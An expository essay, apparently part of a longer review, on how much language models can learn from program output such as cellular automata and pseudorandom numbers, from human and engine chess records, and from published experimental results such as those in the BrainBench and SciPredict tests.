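Chaotic simulations are partly learnable in another way. In the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air currents, a small error in the starting point grows by a factor of about ten trillion over the period Finzi and colleagues chose. They gave a language model the starting point to ten bits of precision and had it predict the final state. Its loss was almost the same as that of a model that wasn't given the starting point. But it had learned which states the system visits and how often, and points sampled from it traced the system's well-known butterfly shape.

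### Printing the steps

If program output is hard to learn from because it omits too many intermediate steps, text that shows those steps should be easier to learn from. Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of Rule 54. One network predicted the last row directly, and another wrote out every fourth row before reaching the last.

With little computation for training and prediction, the direct network gave the shorter two-part description, since producing fifteen extra rows takes a lot of computation. Above a certain amount of computation, the network that wrote the rows suddenly gave the shorter description. Its epiplexity also dropped sharply, probably because it had learned the simple rule and was just applying it. The direct network had meanwhile learned more and more about moving patterns. Including one, three or seven earlier rows with the last one gave no advantage, presumably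 because the rows were still too far apart for the network to work out one from the next.

The network with more epiplexity was therefore the worse predictor at high compute budgets. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point more generally. An observer with very little computation finds no structure in the output of a short program, one with more finds local patterns worth storing, and one with much more can replace those patterns with the program itself. Finzi and colleagues regard the last stage as unusual. For natural data such as text, they expect more computation to keep revealing more structure at any feasible budget.

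Execution traces, like those Meta generated for its Code World Model, are this experiment in a practical form.

### Working out what the page leaves out

Some programs are easy to run and hard to predict because they use something that they don't print. If $z$ stands for the hidden part, the probability of the visible text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(x \mid z)$$

The program picks one $z$, but a predictor has to consider every $z$ that could have produced the text so far. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, about the page of a murder mystery that reveals the killer. To predict the name, a model has to solve the case from the clues, whereas the author may have picked the killer first and invented the clues afterwards.

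In Finzi and colleagues' experiment with hidden cells of Rule 30, the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which went up to five. It would grow this way if the network ran every possible combination of values for the hidden cells through the rule and dropped those that contradicted the visible output. Finzi and colleagues inferred that strategy from the losses and didn't look for it inside the network. If each further hidden cell doubled the work, hiding 40 cells would take 34 billion times as much computation as hiding five. A network can't do that much computation, so it would treat the output as noise for as long as the hidden cells affected it.

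The random tables of symbol probabilities give a much more favourable result. When the table on the page lacks the row for symbol 5, a predictor can look back at every earlier 5 and count what came next. If 2 followed nine of the 20 earlier 5s, the probability of another 2 is probably a little under one half. A transformer can do this counting in parallel, so it needs few layers. Finzi and colleagues' networks had only three. They first learned to read the rows they were given and to use each symbol's overall frequency for the missing rows, and only later learned to count what followed each symbol. Epiplexity was highest when only some rows were missing, because the network then needed both procedures.

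Ordinary random-number generators are closer to the tables than to Rule 30. The simplest kind computes each number from the last by multiplying by a constant, adding another, and keeping the remainder after division by a modulus $m$. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers can learn such sequences with moduli up to $2^{32}$. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) then tested transformers on a widely used family of generators that scrambles each result before outputting it. The models predicted unseen sequences, in some cases from a single bit of each number, and succeeded at tasks that no published conventional attack can solve.

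That last result is unusual because the trained model did something for which no one had published a method. The skill is also narrow and came from specialised training. The amount of output the model needed in context to predict well grew with $\sqrt{m}$. If that trend continued, a generator with a modulus of $2^{64}$ would require about four billion numbers of context, so a web page of digits from such a generator would still be unpredictable to any current model.

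### What the proofs establish

Cryptographers design generators that should resist every feasible method of prediction, and here Finzi and colleagues have theorems. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits, and no test that runs in polynomial time (meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can tell its output from true randomness with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For an observer limited to polynomial time,

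$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_{\text{poly}} \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $\varepsilon$ tiny, the output has nearly the maximum possible entropy and nothing to learn, even though its irreducible loss is at most $k$ bits. The proof turns a good predictor into a test. A model that compressed the output by more than a couple of bits on average would give it noticeably higher probability than it gave random strings. Anyone could then detect the generator by checking the model's probabilities, and by assumption nobody can.

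Finding the program behind the output is no easier than predicting the output. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, some strings of $N$ bits can be produced quickly by a program of about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, but every polynomial-time search has at most a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. For a string of a million bits, the short program would have about a thousand.

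A second theorem concerns order. The irreducible loss on two pieces of text doesn't depend on which comes first, but for a limited observer it can. Let $f$ be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that pairs each $n$-bit string with exactly one other $n$-bit string. Let $X$ be random and $Y = f(X)$. Then for any constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough,

$$H_{\text{poly}}(Y) + H_{\text{poly}}(X \mid Y) > H_{\text{poly}}(X) + H_{\text{poly}}(Y \mid X) + c \log n$$

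If a model given $Y$ assigns the correct $X$ an average probability of $q$, then one sample from the model inverts the function with probability $q$. Since $f$ is one-way, $q$ must be smaller than $1/n^c$ for any $c$, so the loss on $X$ is larger than $c \log n$. This guaranteed gap is small compared with what cryptographers expect. For a function that can only be inverted by guessing, like the hashes that a page prints before their inputs, the gap would be close to $n$ bits.

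Both theorems assume that one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) cites a proof that, for a related measure of order effects, order matters on average if and only if one-way functions exist.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with eight steps of Rule 30. Networks predicting the last row from the first reached the minimum loss, while networks predicting the first row from the last stayed above it at every row width. The paper describes the rule as believed to be one-way. But it isn't a permutation, since a row of all ones and a row of all zeros both lead to all zeros, and an ordinary program can reverse eight steps of it. Each new cell takes its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was one. Someone who guesses 16 adjacent cells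 of the first row can therefore work out the others one at a time from the last row, then check the result. A laptop can try all 65,536 guesses in seconds. The networks' failure shows the limits of small transformers and their training, and isn't evidence of a cryptographic barrier.

### Moves first or board first

The order of the text also mattered in an example without cryptography. Finzi and colleagues took chess games from Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with a line describing the final position either after the moves or before them. They trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters.

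When the moves of a chess game come first, they determine the final position, and a model only has to keep track of the pieces to predict it. When the position comes first, the model has to predict a game that ends there. For example, a black bishop on an unusual square must have got there by some route, and the model can use that information when predicting every move. The two versions have the same irreducible loss, because the position adds no information to a complete list of moves.

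With little computation, the models learned about equally well from both versions and probably picked up only surface patterns in the notation. With more computation, the version with the position first had a higher loss, meaning it was harder to predict, and a higher epiplexity, meaning the models learned more from it. This gave them an advantage in one of two later chess tests. A developer who chose the format with the lower loss would therefore have chosen the one the models learned less from.

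### Models more complex than the program they imitate

Finzi and colleagues argue from this that an observer with limited computation may need a more complex program than the one that produced the data, either because it must infer information the original already had, or because it lacks the computation to run the original and needs a collection of approximations instead. Their argument counts against the common claim that a model trained to maximise the likelihood of its data can at best copy the process that produced the data. That claim, they note, leads easily to the idea of an imitation ceiling.

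The proofs support only a weak form of this. They show that deterministic computation can create entropy for an observer with limited computation, and that if one-way functions exist, so do data sets whose epiplexity grows without limit. But the guaranteed epiplexity grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40. The proof also doesn't identify any such data set.

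In the experiments, which used only toy programs, networks that had to fill in missing table rows learned a counting procedure that the generator lacked and that would fit in a few lines of code. These networks had higher epiplexity than networks given the full table. Comparing epiplexity between networks is fair, but comparing a network's epiplexity with the length of the program it imitates is not, since even a network that learned Rule 15 perfectly would take far more than eight bits to describe.

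Finzi and colleagues haven't proved the general claim, but they think it "likely" that there is no fixed limit on how much more complex the best predictor can be than the generator, even when the predictor has more time. They also suggest, without proof, that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with many kinds of moving patterns, requires an observer with limited computation to know more and more as the board grows.

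Even if the conjecture holds, greater complexity doesn't mean greater ability. A network that predicts Rule 54 from a catalogue of colliding patterns is more complex than the rule but less accurate than running it. The same is true in the paper's comparison with chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned tens of millions of weights from a few hundred bytes of rules, while a short program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly. AlphaZero's knowledge is useful only because no computer could finish that search. A language model's approximations to program output would be useful in the same way if the program took too much computation to run or had been lost, but people can rerun the programs that produced most of the output on the web.

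### Programs that keep learning

The programs discussed so far follow fixed rules, but other programs change as they run. A network learning a video game starts with random moves and adjusts its weights until it plays well. A developer could publish a record of its play from the first attempt to the last.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating a record of another system's learning. Byrnes imagined training a transformer on every move a network makes while learning the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds, then freezing the transformer's weights. The transformer may play like the beginner or like the expert, but Byrnes predicted that it would not go on to discover strategies better than any in the record, as the original network might if it kept training. To do so, it would have to reproduce, in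 the temporary values it computes while reading, what the original achieved through a long sequence of weight changes. A predictor that could search all possible programs would find the learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation that fits in its layers. Byrnes concluded that the only practical way to learn what such an algorithm would discover is to run it.

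This is the problem of the 47 missing rows on a much larger scale. It is also consistent with the networks that learned to count, because counting is a simple kind of learning that a frozen network can do in parallel, and Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a small number of weight updates. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) sets a similar task, in which two-layer transformers with frozen weights have to continue an automaton whose rule never appeared in training. For the simplest automata, they need to read only eight separate outcomes off the opening rows, whereas in a million rounds of practice each round builds on the earlier ones.

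In the main reply, a commenter argued that a language model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. It can write down what it has worked out and read it back, so the sequence of steps can be as long as the text. Byrnes answered that a model that couldn't understand the subject would read its notes with the same weights. A model that had never encountered linear algebra would find its notes on eigenvectors as hard to understand as the textbook, since it would have to work up from matrices again with each new token. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and was not sure that pretraining would build the ability, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it can use.

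The reply is clearly right for cellular automata, because the note is a row of cells and a fixed rule is enough to read it. It is less convincing for a learner whose knowledge is in its weights. A complete record of a million updates to a network with a million weights would contain a trillion numbers, and Byrnes doubts that a shorter summary would be enough. Nobody has run the linear algebra test, and the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 don't settle the question, because those systems did much more than imitate text.

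The reply also shifts from what a model predicts in training to what it writes when sampled. A model training on a published record cannot write notes between moves, so its loss depends on what it can predict in a single pass. It will learn from such text to write useful notes only if the text contains them.

### Which output teaches and which is noise

Whether program output can improve a model depends mainly on how much computation it takes to predict what comes next from the text so far. Hashes, encrypted data and the last line of a long simulation require too much, so the model learns what they look like, spreads its probability evenly over the possible characters, and gains nothing from further examples. Copied text, fixed templates and simple reformatting require so little that the model soon learns all it can from them.

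The useful output is in between. Worked arithmetic, the values of variables at each line, and a compiler's error message just below the faulty code can reward a model for learning a real procedure, because each step is short. A long table that follows an unstated rule can do the same if many rows give independent evidence of the rule, because the model can process them in parallel. A model can still learn regularities from output that is too hard to predict exactly, as happened with the Lorenz system.

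Larger and deeper networks will be able to learn some output that is noise to current models, such as more steps of Rule 30, but not the output of a sound cryptographic generator. Developers who control the program can instead make it print its intermediate results, so that a smaller model can learn the same computation.

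## Chess records: what training on human and engine games produces

The chess engine Stockfish examines far more positions before each move than a transformer could in one pass, but a network can approximate the result of that search by recognising patterns on the board. Chess allows a fairly direct comparison between human and non-human text because human and engine games are recorded in the same notation, both kinds of record are public, and games against opponents of known strength show how much a model has learned.

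### Ratings and records

A player's Elo rating predicts results. When a player rated $R$ meets an opponent rated $R_i$, the player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

$$E_i(R) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) rates language models by playing them against an engine at several fixed strengths and finding the rating $R$ that best fits the results. Ratings are only comparable among players who share opponents, so a rating of 2000 on Lichess, a free chess site, isn't equivalent to 2000 on another site or on a list of engines.

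For *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) collected 17.5 million online games from Lichess, mostly between players rated 1000 to 2000, and 440,000 games by 245 professionals, most of them rated 2000 to 2800. They also found 3 million games between engines rated 2800 to 3700.

All these games are in Portable Game Notation (PGN), which is ordinary text. A game might begin `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`, which means that White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, White moves a knight to f3, and Black moves a knight to c6. Lines above the moves can give the players' names, their ratings and the result. Because the text never shows the board, a language model predicting the next move has to work out where every piece stands from the earlier moves, like someone playing blindfold. Some researchers instead supply the position in a one-line code called FEN, or combine the two, as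 in the experiment that put the final position before or after the moves.

Memorised games help a model only in the opening, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded. Test designers can remove even that help by randomising the opening. The research group Epoch AI generates chess puzzles for language models from games that start with six random moves by each side.

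### What general models received and how well they play

In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. They noted that the recorded moves are often not the best ones. Engine games would also meet this cutoff, but the researchers don't say whether the data included any.

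The best-known result for a general model without later reasoning training comes from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 1755 for it over 181 games on Lichess, mostly against other programs. Other estimates range from about 1700 to 1800. Adam Karvonen (karvonenadam on LessWrong) guessed that the model's training data included a similar collection of games. If so, it played at about the level of the weakest players in that collection. The rating scales may differ, but the result gives no evidence that the model surpassed the people it imitated.

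Chat models from the same period did much worse. The blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish's easiest setting and found gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct far ahead of all the others. The LessWrong post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists possible explanations, including that chat training destroys the skill and that this model had seen more games. A commenter guessed that chess makes up 1 to 4 percent of the documents in OpenAI's training data, and a smaller share of the tokens because games are short, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

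Dynomight then found that much of the problem was the prompt. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the two changes that helped most were showing GPT-4o three examples of the task and having it repeat the whole game before adding a move. With those changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. So chat training had hidden much of the skill without erasing it, and a poor rating can reflect the prompt. At the time, no other company's models played well, which Willison attributes to OpenAI's collection of games.

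Reasoning models, which write out an analysis before they answer, have since played better than models that don't. In late 2025, Kolasani and colleagues tested dozens of models against an opponent that moved at random. Models without reasoning won 0.7 percent of their games on average and lost 72 percent by failing to follow instructions, for instance by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. Reasoning models won 45 percent. But o3 on its low setting, one of OpenAI's best reasoning models of that year, reached a rating of only 758 against a chess engine. The models saw the current position but no earlier moves, so they couldn't simply continue a PGN game like those in pretraining data.

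*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) reported much higher ratings on a scale tied to Lichess. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each model played 32 games. Even against well-matched opponents, that leaves an uncertainty of about 120 points either way, so it is unclear which model is stronger.

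These ratings are weak evidence about pretraining, because both models had extensive later training and reasoned at length before each move, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct just wrote the next move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, suggest that language models are weak at chess partly because developers rarely emphasise it in pretraining, although games are plentiful. They also show how much later training can add. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 120 million tokens, mostly an engine's best moves and best lines of play, then used reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests.

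Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a 3-billion-parameter language model to the internal layers of Leela, a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level by itself. Over seven rounds, the language model analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, Stockfish filtered out the bad moves, and the model trained on the combined analysis. This raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, with Leela attached throughout. A version that read the board as text instead scored 514, the same as a model that had lost every game. QUEEN's strength is therefore evidence about how to connect a language model to an engine, and has little bearing on what a model learns from game records in a web corpus.

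### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers only on Stockfish's evaluations to test whether a transformer could learn an engine's skill at all. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and kept only the positions, about 530 million after removing duplicates. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take 24 years to compute one at a time.

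The largest network had 270 million parameters. Given a position and one legal move, it predicted which of 128 equal bands the winning chance fell into. To choose a move, a program ran the network on every legal move and took the one with the highest predicted chance, without searching ahead.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, above the median grandmaster's. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3 percent of which had starting positions that appeared in its training data. The training positions came from people's games, but most Lichess players are far below the network's level, so its skill came from Stockfish's evaluations.

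The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape, because the network can fail to make progress when many moves all look winning. Programs also punish its occasional tactical blunders more reliably. And since people and programs rarely play each other on the site, the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

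The network's rating of 2895 against humans is not directly comparable to the 2713 that the version of Stockfish behind its training evaluations earned against programs. Against programs, the network rated 414 points lower than Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 8 percent in a match between the two. The network also had help from a rule that steered it away from draws by repetition, and Stockfish could choose among its five best moves when each had an estimated chance of winning above 99 percent.

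A transformer of modest size can approximate a chess engine well. Nardo had left open whether one could when arguing that engine games on the web reward superhuman play. Larger networks did better, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether size alone would close the remaining gap. Adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed stopped helping at about 16 layers. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) found that a standard language-model design does only slightly worse than a network designed to read the whole board at once. Its chess-trained version of Meta's Llama reached an estimated rating of 2630 against Stockfish.

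### Why evaluations teach more than game records

An engine game on a web page contains much less information than these evaluations. Each position in the DeepMind data has about 29 legal moves, so the engine's choice of move conveys at most 4.9 bits. Sorting all 29 moves into 128 bands could convey up to 7 bits per move, or about 200 bits in total. The real amounts are smaller, since many of the values are easy to guess from the others, but only the evaluations show how bad the rejected moves were.

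Ruoss and colleagues measured how much this helps by training three small networks on the same positions. One predicted the value of each legal move, another the value of the position, and the third only Stockfish's best move. The table lists their ratings relative to the third network's.

| What the network predicted | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
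| The value of each legal move | +492 | +252 |
| The value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |

The first network got about 30 times as many examples as the others from the same games, which explains about half of its lead. With equal numbers of examples, the network trained to predict best moves was still about 250 points weaker than the first. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because its training data lacked information about the other moves, though they didn't test this by training on Stockfish's full ranking.

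Ordinary game records are even worse for training because popular openings repeat the same positions. The DeepMind data counts each distinct position once. A small network trained on positions as often as they occur in games solved 50 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 83 percent when each position counted once.

### Copying the engine's moves

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size, 270 million parameters, on about 525 million positions from the DeepMind data. They trained it only to predict Stockfish's best move. In ordinary test positions, the network chose that move 56 percent of the time and never made an illegal move. Yet its rating in very fast games on Lichess was 1550, higher than that of 48.5 percent of players.

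Surprisingly, a network trained on half a billion superhuman moves became only an average player. This is partly because a game lasts dozens of moves and a single blunder can lose it, so agreeing with Stockfish most of the time isn't enough. The network also saw only the current position, which let opponents escape with draws by repetition. Its rating isn't directly comparable with the DeepMind network's, which comes from slower games against different opponents. But the rating does show that a model trained on superhuman moves can still play far below that level.

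Mészáros and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to see how the network would handle positions unlike its training data. They had removed from that data every position with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on some stranger ones.

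| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 white knights and four rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network's play weakened far more than its ability to follow the rules. The 23 percent is partly explained by starting positions having several good moves, but the network failed completely on the board crowded with knights. In full games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, it earned a Lichess rating of 1571, about the same as in normal chess. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, though, it dropped from third place out of six in normal chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect the results differ because people also lose their memorised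 openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as usual. One of DeepMind's smaller networks lost about 500 rating points in Chess960 against programs.

In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network's rating was 1178, better than about 8 percent of players. A searching engine that knows the rules of a variant can play it without having seen any games of it. The network had learned what Stockfish's search usually finds in familiar kinds of position, which applies to fewer positions than the search itself does.

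Karvonen came closest to comparing human and engine records directly, by training small language models on game text alone, some on games Stockfish played and others on human games from Lichess. The model trained only on Stockfish's games was 100 to 200 Elo points stronger, which would give it an expected score of 64 to 76 percent against the model trained on human games.

Karvonen added two caveats. The test opponent was Stockfish, which favours a model trained on Stockfish's games. The engine data also included some games against an opponent that moved at random, added in the hope of helping the model handle unusual positions. The advantage might therefore come partly from familiarity with the opponent or from more varied data, rather than only from better moves.

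The strong engine also always played White in the engine games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* tested one of Karvonen's models and found that it played at a rating of about 2000 as White but lost every game as Black, for an overall rating of 1301. Predicting Black's moves in the engine games usually meant predicting the weaker side's moves. The training objective did not reward the model for applying what it had learned about White's play to Black's moves.

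### Outplaying everyone in the data

Zhang and colleagues provide the control experiment in *Transcendence*, where models trained without any engine games beat the players they imitated. A model that plays better than ordinary people after training on engine games therefore hasn't necessarily gained anything from the engine, and might have improved on its sources in some other way.

Three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, learned chess from human games on Lichess, written in PGN. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The training data contained moves and results but no ratings or board positions. The models then played 300 games each against Stockfish at three low levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

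When sampled at an extremely low temperature, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. The first had trained only on players rated 1000 or below, so it played about 500 points above the strongest players in its data. The second exceeded the strongest players in its data by about 200. At a temperature of 1, which follows the predicted probabilities exactly, the advantage disappeared.

When a game record doesn't identify the players, as with any text that doesn't identify its source, the prediction that minimizes log loss is an average of what the possible players would do. Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking a player at random and letting that player move. The average quality of the moves is therefore the average over the players, which can't exceed the quality of the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely in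 every position.

Lowering the temperature to $\tau$ changes the probability of a move from $p(y)$ to

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

which favours the most popular move more strongly as $\tau$ falls. Suppose a position has one good move and three bad ones. Each player finds the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise errs at random, choosing each bad move 20 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 40 percent of the time, just like the players. At 0.5 it does so 57 percent of the time, at 0.25 it does so 84 percent of the time, and near zero it always does. The model has in effect taken a vote, in which the good move wins because the mistakes are split three ways.

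The vote works only if players make different mistakes. If 60 percent of players fall into a trap and 40 percent find the good move, a model at low temperature will fall into it every time, and so play worse than the average player in that position.

In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice also rose, from 23 to 30 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often move sensibly and then lose the game through a few blunders, which differ from one player to the next.

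The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because these players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player's mistakes may be ones that many others at that level share. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

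That check covers only openings, early middlegames and endgames, since later middlegame positions rarely recur. It also leaves open another explanation, that a network of 50 million parameters may not be able to play much better whatever its data, because it has to track the board from the moves alone. None of the three models got far beyond 1500. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

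### What engine games add

Low-temperature sampling can only choose a move that many people already play, so it removes individual players' errors but not the errors they share. Zhang and colleagues note that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

Engine games can correct errors that human players share. In the position with the trap, the tempting move would still be the most common one after a thousand more human games, but an engine that detects the trap plays the right move every time. Training a model to predict the engine's moves therefore rewards learning whatever distinguishes this position from one where the tempting move is sound. This holds whether a minority of people find the right move or no human would consider it.

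It is hard to tell from these experiments how much this adds in practice. Karvonen's is the only direct comparison of human and engine records, and the difference it found, 100 to 200 points, is smaller than the 500 points that low temperature alone gave the weakest of the *Transcendence* models. The DeepMind network's grandmaster-level play is much better evidence that something beyond voting is possible, since no experiment has shown that voting among ordinary players produces anything close to it. But that network learned from billions of evaluations generated for the purpose. A cleaner test would train two identical networks, one on human games and the other on the same number of engine games, sample both at low temperature, and use opponents that resemble neither data set.

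Ruoss and colleagues think supervised training of this kind is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the engine that supplied the labels, and their best network was much weaker than that engine. Voting might help here too if a model trained on games by many engines with different weaknesses, but none of these studies tried that.

In a mixed corpus, low temperature can hide what a model has learned from engines. Suppose that one game in ten comes from an engine that always avoids the trap, while people still fall into it 60 percent of the time. If nothing in the text indicates who is playing, the move that falls into the trap has a probability of 54 percent and the good move 46 percent. At low temperature the model therefore falls into the trap, even if it has learned to predict the engine's move. Engine games would have to make up more than a sixth of the total for the good move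 to become the more likely one. If a header names two engines, the model can disregard the human games, and a long run of engine-like moves can have nearly the same effect.

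## Measurements, experimental results and events recorded by people

Papers, weather tables, price lists and news reports record facts that no program can reproduce, such as melting points and election results, whereas anyone can reproduce a chess engine's move by running the engine again. A model that learned to predict these documents might therefore do something that people with computers can't.

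### Why people run experiments

A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argued that predicting the results section of a paper requires a model of whatever the experiment studied, and that people wouldn't have needed the experiment if they already had such a model. The commenter also said that zero loss on stock prices would take "insanely high levels of capability".

Better foresight lowers a model's loss on results sections, even when that foresight already exceeds a human's. But researchers often get the result they expected, and run the experiment anyway to measure the size of an effect or because an expectation won't persuade a sceptic. A model that shared a good researcher's expectations would therefore already predict many results sections well. Foresight beyond the researchers' own can lower the loss further only where they are wrong or unsure.

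Prices and match scores have high irreducible loss, so even a predictor with the lowest possible log loss can only give calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. Suppose a table records whether a share rose or fell each day. Giving each outcome a probability of 50 percent results in a loss of 0.6931 nats per day. A forecaster who is right 52 percent of the time and gives each prediction a probability of 52 percent has an average loss of 0.6923 nats. That edge could be worth a lot of money to a trader, but it lowers the loss by only 0.0008 nats per day.

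Better forecasting can reduce loss more on experimental results than on share prices. If a sentence reports that some quantity either increased or decreased, a calibrated forecaster who is right 63 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.66 nats, and one who is right 81 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.49. That gain is about 200 times larger than the one on share prices. However, a paper offers few chances to make this gain, because the title and abstract usually state the finding long before the results section, so foresight mostly helps on the few words that first reveal the result.

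Training also rewards hindsight, since a model can predict a football score by remembering it from another page. Models trained only on old text give some idea of how much memory helps. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several of them on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Each model's loss began to rise around the date its training text ended and was higher overall for later events. Changes in the writing may also contribute to the rise. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which used Chinese annals, loss rose even for a model whose training collection contained the test work.

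### Choosing the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, the best-known test of whether models can predict results. Neuroscientists rewrote the findings of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They left the background and methods unchanged. The team measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

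Fifteen language models, all since superseded, averaged 81.4 percent on BrainBench. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent, or 66.2 percent when the team counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that item. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Models tuned for conversation did worse than their base models. BrainBench scores the probabilities that pretraining adjusts, so it is more direct evidence about pretraining than most later studies, which are based on finished chat systems' answers to questions.

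To check whether the papers were in the models' training data, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, papers known to be in a model's training data looked much the same as papers known to be absent, so the check would probably miss an abstract that appeared only once in the training data. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which is more reassuring.

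Training a model from scratch gives a firmer guarantee that it saw only the earlier literature than exists for the bigger models that scored 81 percent. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary built for the field on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63 percent, level with the experts, and a version about six times larger beat them. So a small network can match specialists on this test using only the earlier literature.

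A subtler kind of leakage affects all of these scores. Scientists already know their result when they write the opening sentences of an abstract, so an opening that dwells on the hippocampus may hint that the hippocampus will turn out to matter. Accuracy fell sharply when the team showed models only the altered sentences, so the models do use the rest of the abstract, but this doesn't show whether they use the method or the hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that success doesn't depend on following an experiment from its method to its outcome.

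### Results that appeared after training

Later studies mostly describe the experiment in new words and ask the model for the outcome. The usual safeguard against testing a model on results it was trained on is to use only results published after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Without a safeguard, a high score is hard to interpret. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, whose results could easily have been in the training data.

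*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that specialists wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. The questions were multiple choice or required a number or a written prediction. Models from late 2025 and earlier got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they rated unpredictable without an experiment to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when the gap in perplexity was larger, so a model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its written self-assessment lacks.

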